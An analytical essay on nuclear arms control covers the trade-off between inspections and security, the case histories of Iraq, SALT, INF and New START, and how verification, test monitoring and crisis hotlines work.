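Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

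The Iraqi case is strong evidence that a state with no forbidden weapons may still refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted unlimited inspections and the war would not have happened. That is less certain, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Their model also leaves out Washington's mistake of seeing a violation that did not exist, because the only error the monitoring state can make in it is to miss a real one.

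Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty thought it could count them without inspections. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories were much harder to monitor, because a state could quickly turn either to military use. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that inspectors would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

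Even the naval limits were not fully enforced. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could miss small excesses in a ship's tonnage, but the governments at the time thought these mattered little.

The Cold War cases show how better satellites could make a deal possible. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By 1972 American satellites could count Soviet silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers and needed no inspectors. The missile balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in missiles, whereas SALT I left it ahead in silos for intercontinental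 missiles.

The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The amount of spending makes the cases important, but we can't tell from it how much rivals would have avoided spending if inspections had been harmless.

### When political upheaval makes a deal possible

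The trade-off helps explain why agreements are rare, but it is less useful for explaining why one becomes possible in a particular year. Vaynman thinks part of the answer is domestic political volatility, meaning changes in a country's politics that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or mass protests. Such changes make a rival less sure of its earlier judgement of the country, even if it can't tell whether the new government will be better or worse.

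States that already cooperate informally may hedge against the other side changing course by writing down their understanding and adding light monitoring. After elections had brought new leaders to power in both countries, India and Pakistan did something like this at Lahore in 1999, agreeing to warn each other of missile tests. States that expect to be cheated may instead take a risk on a deal with intrusive inspections.

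Suppose an inspected deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies and −2 if the rival cheats. A deal without inspections is worth 5 if the rival complies, because the government keeps its own secrets, and −6 if the rival cheats. A government that thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat should refuse both deals. If a new leader in the rival country reduces that estimate to 60%, the inspected deal is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2, or 0.4, while the uninspected deal is worth −1.6. The government should then accept the inspected deal, even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

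Vaynman tests the theory with her Adversarial Agreements Dataset, comparing pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. Her doctoral dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), used an earlier version of the dataset covering 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. Whether volatility led to light or heavy monitoring depended on how the two states had previously regarded each other. The book adds case studies of the INF Treaty, Lahore, the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

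These are average effects. Governments change often and sign few agreements, so most political upheavals lead to no agreement. Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave Moscow and Beijing a good reason to reconsider what Washington wanted, but no new limits followed. Washington has had less reason to reconsider what Moscow and Beijing want, because Putin and Xi have both led their countries without a break since 2012.

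### Does arms control fail when states need it most?

The strategist Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when it is least needed. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official at an American think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, develops the point in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025). He argues that the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to overturn it, and that their nuclear forces serve that purpose. He concludes that they will either reject limits that matter or cheat on them. He favours keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning talks into negotiations. His institute made a similar argument in August 2026, describing hostile political goals as "the priority drivers of their armaments" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

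Egel and Vaynman reply that negotiators do not need trust, only a limit that each side sees as beneficial. Coe and Vaynman's model supports them, because A and B want opposite things throughout and can still make a deal. Trachtenberg's case therefore depends on whether Russia and China value their build-ups more than anything they could get by restraining them. In the model, A has to offer B better terms elsewhere in exchange for B's restraint. Trachtenberg would refuse to make such concessions, while Egel and Vaynman want Washington at least to consider limits on missile defence.

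Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty of 1972. American officials expected limits on defences to make the Soviet Union want fewer offensive missiles, but it went on to build its largest force of missiles able to destroy American ones. This shows that a limit on one kind of weapon may not restrain the building of another. It is weaker evidence that Moscow would ignore a direct limit, because SALT I capped launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile.

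The INF Treaty gives some support to each side of the debate. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva because new American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe. Coe and Vaynman blame the failure of this round on inspections. The United States had proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and which American officials later decided they could not accept at their own factories. But inspections were probably not the main obstacle in 1983, since the Soviet delegation left over the American missiles and the two governments had not agreed on how many missiles each could keep.

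Talks resumed in March 1985, and Gorbachev became Soviet leader the same month. The United States later settled for a form of inspection that exposed fewer secrets, and Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence. Neither government was sure of the other. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noted that Reagan was politically weaker after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

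Gray's supporters can fairly say that the INF Treaty became possible only after Soviet aims had changed. But American officials could not be certain of this when they negotiated, so they asked for intrusive inspections, as Vaynman's theory predicts. If they had waited for proof of good intentions, they might have missed the chance to reach an agreement.

The superpowers also kept informally observing SALT II through some very bad years, including the war in Afghanistan and the crisis of 1983. In 1985 Reagan ordered the dismantling of a missile submarine to stay within the treaty's limits. He abandoned those limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States exceeded one of them that November by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. The INF Treaty followed about a year later, so the end of one set of limits did not rule out another. But SALT II was negotiated when relations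 were better, and neither country had to win new concessions from the other to keep observing it.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a test case for Trachtenberg's argument about cheating. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they would be harder to use in a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union built this one deep in Siberia, and American satellites found it in 1983. Egel and Vaynman point out that neither this violation nor Soviet breaches of SALT II stopped the two governments from negotiating the INF Treaty and START I. The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, before the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the radar.

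The United States responded to the violation by saying it would not conclude START I until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. In 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. This worked because Moscow wanted the next treaty. A state that doesn't want another agreement has less reason to correct its violations, and the United States eventually left the INF Treaty when Russia would not admit to breaking it.

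Trachtenberg goes too far when he says that arms control must fail. Gray's milder claim has more support, because the superpowers agreed to no new limits on their nuclear forces between the invasion of Afghanistan and the INF Treaty, although they kept many of the old ones. Bad relations seem to make negotiating new limits much harder than keeping existing ones. That is discouraging now that New START has expired and there is no treaty to extend.

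### Linkage

Linkage means making arms control depend on a rival's conduct in another dispute. In 1969 the Nixon administration delayed talks on strategic weapons partly because it hoped for Soviet help over Vietnam. China also used linkage in July 2024, when its Foreign Ministry said it was holding off on a new round of arms control talks because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. The two governments had held the previous round in November 2023.

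Six months before China suspended the talks, Weisiger (2024) wrote in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems eager for limits invites its rival to demand something in return, as Russia did over Ukraine. Similarly, the more Americans stress the value of a hotline, the more China can show its resolve by not answering.

Linking arms control talks to another dispute works only if the other side wants the talks more than what it must give up. The United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, so China's suspension of the talks did not achieve its stated aim. China lost little, because the talks had produced no limits. Weisiger thinks leaders have not seen enough danger to make arms control urgent, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962. He is not sure another crisis would help, since it might convince Russia that nuclear threats work.

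Gorbachev had more success when he gave up linkage. At his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he insisted that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also include limits on the American missile defence programme, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty that December. He still disliked the programme, but he had decided not to let it block a useful treaty.

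### Why China refuses three-way limits

Washington has asked for limits that cover the United States, Russia and China together. China's main public objection is that the other two have far larger arsenals and should make deep cuts first. China also describes its own force as the minimum it needs and points to its no-first-use pledge. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same promise to one another. The United States has not accepted, partly because its allies rely on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

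China also has a military reason to refuse. As described earlier, an attacker that does not know which of China's roughly 320 new silos hold missiles needs about 640 warheads to aim two at each. If inspectors found missiles in only 100 of them, an attacker could ignore the rest and use 200. Inspections of American silos would reveal much less, because nearly all of those silos are already known to hold missiles. The same inspection rules would therefore reduce China's security more than that of the United States.

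American officials want China included because a treaty with Russia alone would restrict the United States while China kept expanding its arsenal. Deterring both rivals is difficult, and Trachtenberg worries that one might attack while the United States was busy with the other. Allies might also doubt that the United States could protect them from two nuclear powers at once.

The three governments would then have to agree on numbers. An equal ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy two and a half times as many warheads as it now owns. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a sixth of the American stockpile. If American planners wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and each of those countries wanted as many as the United States, only zero warheads each would satisfy all three. The naval powers faced a similar problem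 in 1922, when the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of capital ships for every ten of theirs. Japan accepted, but in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Egel and Vaynman think three-way talks are worth exploring because three states are few enough to respond directly to each other's moves, but they warn that a deal acceptable to two may be unacceptable to the third. Gottemoeller has instead proposed that the United States negotiate with Russia and China in parallel. Trachtenberg dismisses her proposal because he thinks neither country wants restraint, but if the talks were separate, China's refusal would at least not block a deal with Russia.

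If talks with China began, Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests starting with weapons that satellites can already count, as SALT I did. Missile silos are the obvious candidate. The two countries' numbers are also much closer here than in warheads, since China has 320 new silos and the United States deploys 400 land-based missiles. But a limit on silos would not cover China's truck-mounted missiles, and Beijing could respond by building more of those.

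## Verification, and what remains when inspections stop

A country can count another's missile silos by satellite, but it normally cannot see how many warheads the missile inside each silo carries. New START limited warheads as well as launchers, so the United States and Russia had to exchange information that satellites could not provide and let inspectors check some of it. Most of this system stopped working between 2020 and 2023, so it is possible to see what each part contributed.

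### What each part of the system revealed

National technical means, such as satellites, cover a whole country and work without the other side's permission. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so satellites were the main safeguard against hidden ones. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors or concealing weapons from them. According to CFR, the ban on interference also gave both governments some confidence that the other was not attacking their early-warning systems.

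Twice a year, each side declared the total number of warheads on its missiles, which satellites could not determine, and gave separate figures for each base. Notifications kept the declarations up to date. For instance, when a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, its government had five days to report it, which helped the other side's analysts understand why the silo was empty. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American satellites could look for it.

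Unique identifiers showed whether two sightings were of the same missile. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each side put a permanent number on every missile and heavy bomber and copied each deployed missile's number onto or near its launcher. Without these numbers, a state could have passed off an extra missile as one it had already declared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a US Senate committee that expected the United States to learn the "deployment and maintenance routine" of each Russian missile and bomber.

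Telemetry is the data a missile transmits during a test flight. It reveals how the missile performs, which counting deployed missiles cannot show. Under New START, each side shared recordings from up to five launches a year. START I had required much more, but New START did not limit new types of missile, so verifying it required less of the data, according to the Arms Control Association.

The two governments also needed somewhere to argue about what the evidence meant, and their Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Russian inspectors, for example, objected to the hard covers that the United States placed over the warheads of its Trident submarine missiles, because they worried that a cover might hide more than eight warheads (Morić and Korda 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). More satellite pictures would not have settled that dispute. New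 START's rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", but Gottemoeller told CFR that such disagreements are inevitable however detailed a treaty is.

### One inspection, from notice to warhead count

Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were "Type Two", mostly at sites such as storage and repair facilities. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One inspection combined two of the older kinds and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

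Inspectors counted missile warheads only during Type One inspections, and only on one missile each time. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the procedure. An American inspection of a Russian silo would go as follows:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, the United States announces that a team of up to ten inspectors is coming, but does not name the base.
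2. Within four hours of arriving in Russia, the team leader names the base. If fewer than half of its deployed missiles are there, the team may choose another.
3. Within an hour of the time set for naming the base, Russia must freeze activity there. No missile may leave, and no crew may open a silo or start work on warheads.
4. Russia has 24 hours to bring the team to the base, where escorts hand over a list of how many warheads each deployed missile carries. Only then do the inspectors choose a missile.
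5. The inspectors confirm the silo's position with a satellite receiver and watch the door open. They keep the top of the silo in view, normally from within 50 metres, while the crew removes the front of the missile, which holds the re-entry vehicles. Each re-entry vehicle is a cone that carries one warhead.
6. The crew takes the front section to a room that the inspectors have searched and whose exits they watch or seal. There, out of the inspectors' sight, it puts covers over the re-entry vehicles.
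7. Each inspector has up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. If Russia says that another object on the missile is not nuclear, it has to demonstrate this, for instance with a neutron detector. The inspectors then search the room again for anything the crew removed.

The fourth step made lying risky because Russia had to state a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. The hour before the freeze was a weakness because, according to Morić and Korda, American inspectors saw that it often gave Russia enough time to move mobile launchers off the base.

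### How much a few inspections can find

Suppose a country has 60 sites and is cheating at 3 of them. If inspectors visit 18 different sites at random, 42 go unvisited, and the inspectors miss the cheating only if all three bad sites are among those 42. The chance of that is

(42 × 41 × 40) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.34.

The inspectors therefore have about a 0.66 chance of finding at least one violation in a year.

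Under New START, each side could check only ten missiles a year for extra warheads. If a country with 400 missiles put three extra warheads on each of 20 missiles, it would gain 60 warheads, and ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If it did the same to 120 missiles, it would gain 360 warheads, and the chance would rise to about 97%. The inspections were therefore much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one, and a large one would matter more in a war.

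A government deciding whether to cheat faces more risk than a 0.66 chance of discovery implies. If the three bad sites stayed bad for three years, the chance would rise to 0.96. Inspectors can also go where satellite pictures or odd notifications have made them suspicious, rather than choosing sites at random. The cheating government has to keep its false declarations consistent with everything else the other side sees, and a single discovery could end the treaty and lead its rival to upload warheads. Even with a 0.66 chance of discovery, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the gain from success is about twice the loss from exposure.

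The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) also lists deterrence among the benefits of inspections, because the fear of being caught discouraged Russia from making false declarations about its warheads.

### From Crimea to the pandemic

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that by about April 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections in total and exchanged 19,852 notifications, or about six a day. Nine years at the maximum of 36 inspections a year would have produced 324, so the pace can hardly have dropped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though the United States imposed sanctions in response.

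The two sides agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the total number of inspections remained at 328. They had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by the time of the 2023 suspensions, when the notifications also stopped.

Inspections continued after war began in Europe in 2014, but they stopped during the pandemic and did not resume. One likely reason is that they had become routine. Ending them in 2014 would have required a deliberate decision, which neither the Russian nor the American leader made. By 2022 they had already stopped, so leaders had to decide to restart them while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine.

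Countries also lose expertise when inspections stop for a long time. Elliott told CFR that experienced inspectors used to teach the next generation and that this training has now stopped, although he thinks the United States can rebuild it. The Federation of American Scientists says that cuts at the State Department and other agencies have left Washington less able to carry out a new agreement.

### What Washington could still say about Russian warheads

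American satellites can still count Russian silos, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Mobile launchers are harder to count because Russia can move and hide them. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, thought each side could probably still confirm without inspections that the other was keeping to the limits on delivery vehicles and launchers, but would be less confident about the limit on warheads.

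The State Department's annual reports to Congress support that view. The 2022 entry comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the 2023 entry comes from NTI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year covered | American judgement on Russia's 1,550-warhead limit |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year, and any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
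| 2023 | The United States could not confirm compliance, but Russia had not gone above the limit on a large scale |
| 2024 | The United States could not confirm compliance. Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times. The United States had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale excess |

Part of the difficulty was that Russia was already close to the limit. It declared 1,474 warheads in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Its last declaration, that September, was 1,549, one below the limit. One of Russia's newer submarines can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so its return from long-term maintenance could add as many as 96 warheads. Russia could therefore have exceeded the limit for a few months without planning to break out of the treaty.

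The suspicion that Russia exceeded the limit in 2024 came from national technical means. American intelligence can evidently estimate warhead numbers indirectly, perhaps from which submarines and missiles are in service, but only roughly. If analysts knew the average load on 300 missiles only to within one warhead, their total could be off by 300 in either direction, about a fifth of the limit. Elliott expects the range of estimates to widen as the old data age, and military commanders to ask for more weapons in response.

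The U.S. State Department did not think new inspections and data would have removed all its doubts about 2024. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. On this evidence, the loss of inspections made it hard for the United States to rule out a small violation, but it remained fairly sure that there was no large one, at least for the first few years.

The public may learn less now that New START has ended. While it was in force, the president had to certify to the Senate every year that American satellites and other sensors could adequately monitor Russia, and to report on how the treaty was working. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that these duties ended with the treaty.

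### Monitoring nuclear tests

One important monitoring system does not depend on relations between Washington and Moscow. The organisation set up to prepare for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors from Vienna. About nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are working. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, hydrophones detect explosions in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth group collects radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Every state that has signed the treaty can see the data.

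The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton (the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). About two weeks later, a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. Russia kept its stations in the network after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty in 2023. But a host government can still cut off data. Several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting in August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site.

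Very small tests are the network's main weakness. In February 2026 DiNanno, the American arms control official, alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it by decoupling. China denied this. Robert Floyd, who heads the Vienna organisation, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. He said the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were too far below that level for the data to show their cause.

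American officials put the magnitude at 2.75. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

Without muffling, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes. In a 1966 American experiment, detonating a nuclear device in a large cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. With that much muffling, an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes would produce the same reading. The signal recorded in Kazakhstan could therefore have come from a small conventional blast, a muffled nuclear test or a minor earthquake. The United States may have other intelligence, but the seismic data neither prove its accusation against China nor rule out a nuclear test.

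Radioactive gas would be stronger evidence, but a small explosion deep underground may release too little to detect. The test-ban treaty provides for inspections to settle such cases only once it is in force. Tests with a nuclear yield of only a few kilograms would be even harder to identify, because from a distance they would look much like experiments the treaty permits.

### Verifying without inspectors

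Morić and Korda's report, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes "cooperative technical means", under which the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each country would also make its nuclear forces easier for the other's satellites to observe. This could be a formal treaty or an informal agreement, and other nuclear powers could join.

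The inspecting state would choose a silo and name a time, and the host's crew would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. Commercial satellite pictures may not be sharp enough for this. The best ones in the report show details about 30 centimetres across, and Morić and Korda could not tell from one of them whether a submarine's open launch tubes held missiles or only protective seals. Government satellites take sharper pictures. An American one that Trump posted online in 2019 showed details of 10 centimetres or less. The host could also light the silo or put a radar reflector in an empty one.

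Radar satellites would watch bomber bases at night and through cloud, and an AI program would count the aircraft of each type. In clear weather, optical satellites would read a code painted on each bomber. Satellites could also look for crews loading missiles into silos. An American laboratory estimated in 2000 that loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, so satellites that passed more often than that would have a good chance of seeing the loading.

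The proposal goes further than New START by covering warheads in storage. Analysts can find tracks that are invisible in an ordinary photograph by comparing two radar images of the same ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses this method to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites. Compacted sand or metal chains laid across the road to a warhead store would make a passing lorry easier to detect, and AI programs would alert analysts to unusual activity.

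Counting the warheads on missiles is the hardest part of verification without inspections. Morić and Korda suggest that crews uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles for a passing satellite. Under New START, inspectors watched the missile from the moment the silo door opened, but a single satellite has a site in view for only a few minutes. The crew has to open the missile beforehand and could use that time to remove a warhead. Morić and Korda propose giving too little notice for this, but the crew still needs enough notice to open the missile.

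They also suggest the simpler method of counting a fixed number of warheads for every missile of a given type, but the two sides would have to agree on the number. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. If each counted as eight, the more than 200 that the United States deploys would exceed the limit of 1,550 by themselves. If each counted as five, the United States could add three to every missile without breaking the rule.

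AI analysis could create disputes of its own. If a program checked 50 storage sites every day and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, it would raise about 180 a year. Analysts could dismiss many of them, but the two governments would need something like the old consultative commission to discuss the rest.

Morić and Korda admit that their scheme could miss cheating involving only a few weapons, and that it would at first be less reliable than inspections. They think it would be easier to negotiate because no foreign officers would enter a base. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because in 2023 Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, neither of which required an American to enter the country. Russia might also refuse to expose bombers at agreed times while Ukraine is attacking their bases, and China would have to show which of its silos are empty.

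The case is stronger for a deal that limits only launchers, because satellites can already count most of them and the host would have to reveal less. A state could also start allowing verification without a deal. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) discusses "demonstrative verification" for space security as well as nuclear weapons. For example, whenever a submarine was in port, the United States could leave the hatches open over any of the 56 missile tubes it disabled under New START, so that Russia could check by satellite for missiles inside.

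## Hotlines, notifications and rules for military encounters

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested in a letter that he could remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The American embassy in Moscow received the letter late that afternoon, but the last part did not reach Washington for almost 12 hours. Before President Kennedy answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. An American spy plane strayed over Siberia the same day, and Khrushchev later complained that his forces could have mistaken it for a bomber. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that a telegraph company's messenger collected his coded cables by bicycle. Khrushchev announced his final acceptance over the radio to save time.

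The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than telephones because both sides thought leaders could easily misunderstand each other when speaking. Each government wrote in its own language, so the other had the original text as well as its own translation. Operators sent test messages every hour to make sure the machines worked. Satellites later replaced the cable, and the two sides added fax machines and then email.

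### What a fast message can and cannot do

A government can use a crisis channel to correct a mistake, explain an accident or make an offer, but the channel doesn't make a message credible if the government would send the same message when lying.

Suppose a missile from state B sinks one of state A's ships, and A's officials think there is a 20% chance that B has begun an attack. B then sends a message calling the launch an accident. If B would be equally likely to send that message whether or not it was attacking, the message should not change A's estimate, however fast it arrives. But B might also tell A that it is ordering its bombers to land, which A can check by satellite. If a government that had made a mistake would land its bombers 90% of the time and an attacker only 5%, seeing them land should reduce A's estimate to about 1%.

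The channel helps in the second case because A learns where to look and has a reason to wait. It is therefore most useful for sending facts that the other side can check, and both superpowers used it this way in 1967.

### The June 1967 war

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in an international crisis during the Six-Day War. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, began to arrive just before 8 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, hours after Israel attacked Egypt. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that he had to have it connected to the White House. Kosygin wanted an end to the fighting and asked President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Johnson replied about an hour later that he also wanted the war to stop. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

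On 6 June Egypt claimed that American carrier aircraft had joined the Israeli attack. Johnson denied it to Kosygin, adding "you know where our carriers are", and asked him to correct the Egyptians. Soviet ships had been following the American fleet, so Moscow could see that the claim was false.

Two days later Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the scene, which was close to Egypt, and Soviet or Egyptian officers could have taken them for an attack force. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. About an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The link let Johnson explain the flights while an explanation could still prevent a misunderstanding.

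The most dangerous message came on 10 June, as Israeli troops were advancing into Syria. Kosygin wrote that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop within hours. Johnson's advisers checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". They could not tell from the message whether Kosygin meant the threat.

Johnson told Kosygin that the United States was pressing Israel to stop and that Israel had promised to do so. He also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but did not mention it on the hotline, because he expected the Soviet ships nearby to report the move. Israel and Syria stopped fighting that day.

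The hotline probably made the crisis on 10 June easier to manage, because Johnson could tell Kosygin about the pressure on Israel before Moscow acted. But it also delivered Kosygin's threat within minutes, which left Johnson less time to think. Israel had nearly finished taking the ground it wanted, so the fighting might have ended that day anyway. The exchanges about the carriers and the *Liberty* are better evidence of the hotline's value, because each dealt with a specific fact that the other side might have misunderstood.

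Leaders also used the link during the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. But when Brezhnev warned on 24 October 1973 that he might send troops to Egypt, he did so through Dobrynin's embassy instead. That warning led to the American alert described earlier.

In December 1979 President Carter used the Moscow-Washington hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops. Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president, so Carter publicly called the reply false. The hotline had worked, but Brezhnev's answer made Carter trust him less.

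### Rules at sea

Few military encounters reach a head of state. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, crossed each other's bows and pointed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

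The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the US secretary of the navy, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules were that:

- ships watching another navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision;
- crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships;
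- ships must not shine searchlights on another ship's bridge;
- each side must signal its intentions when ships manoeuvre close together;
- each side must give sailors three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Naval officers from both countries also meet every year to review recent incidents. A captain who has broken the rules may therefore have to explain the incident to his own superiors before they discuss it with the other navy. The agreement does not set a minimum distance between ships or limit how many ships there are or where they may go. This made it easy to accept, but it left the two countries' legal disputes unresolved. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because of one such dispute, over the right of warships to pass through coastal waters.

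### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow the following April. Duty officers staff them day and night. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. The centres exchange standardised notices, so an officer in Moscow only has to read the entries for date and place, not judge the tone of an American message. New START accounted for most of these notices until 2023.

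Since May 1988, a separate agreement has required each country to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. A 1989 agreement requires two weeks' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

Lying is much less of a problem with launch notices, because the other side's satellites and radars will soon show whether the missile flies as announced. A state could disguise an attack as an announced test, but the notice would cover only one missile on one path, and a disarming attack needs hundreds of missiles.

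A launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a submarine-launched missile. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the communications case used to order a nuclear launch. The rocket fell into the sea away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close this came to disaster. Relations were good at the time, which would have made an attack seem unlikely.

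Russia has kept using the risk reduction centre during the war in Ukraine. On 21 November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing its first Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Moscow said the 1988 agreement did not require a warning because the missile's range was too short. It still had a strong reason to give one, since the United States would detect the launch but could not tell what the missile carried.

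### Lines between forces in Syria and Ukraine

Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, when the United States and its allies were already flying missions there against Islamic State. A Russian general delivered the first warning in person at the American embassy in Baghdad about an hour before the strikes. In October the two defence ministries agreed on safety rules for their aircraft and a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian air base in Syria.

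Russia announced it was suspending the Syrian arrangement in April 2017, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base. It did so again that June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian aircraft. Officers were talking again soon after each announcement. Russia could show its anger by announcing a suspension, but its pilots still needed to avoid American aircraft.

The line in Syria was tested harder on the night of 7 February 2018, when a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a base held by American troops and their Kurdish allies. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not theirs. The United States then bombed the force for several hours and killed dozens, perhaps hundreds. This answer from the Russians was at best incomplete, but it may have helped contain the fighting. Once Moscow had disowned the attackers, the United States could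 strike them without attacking the Russian army, and Moscow had less reason to retaliate.

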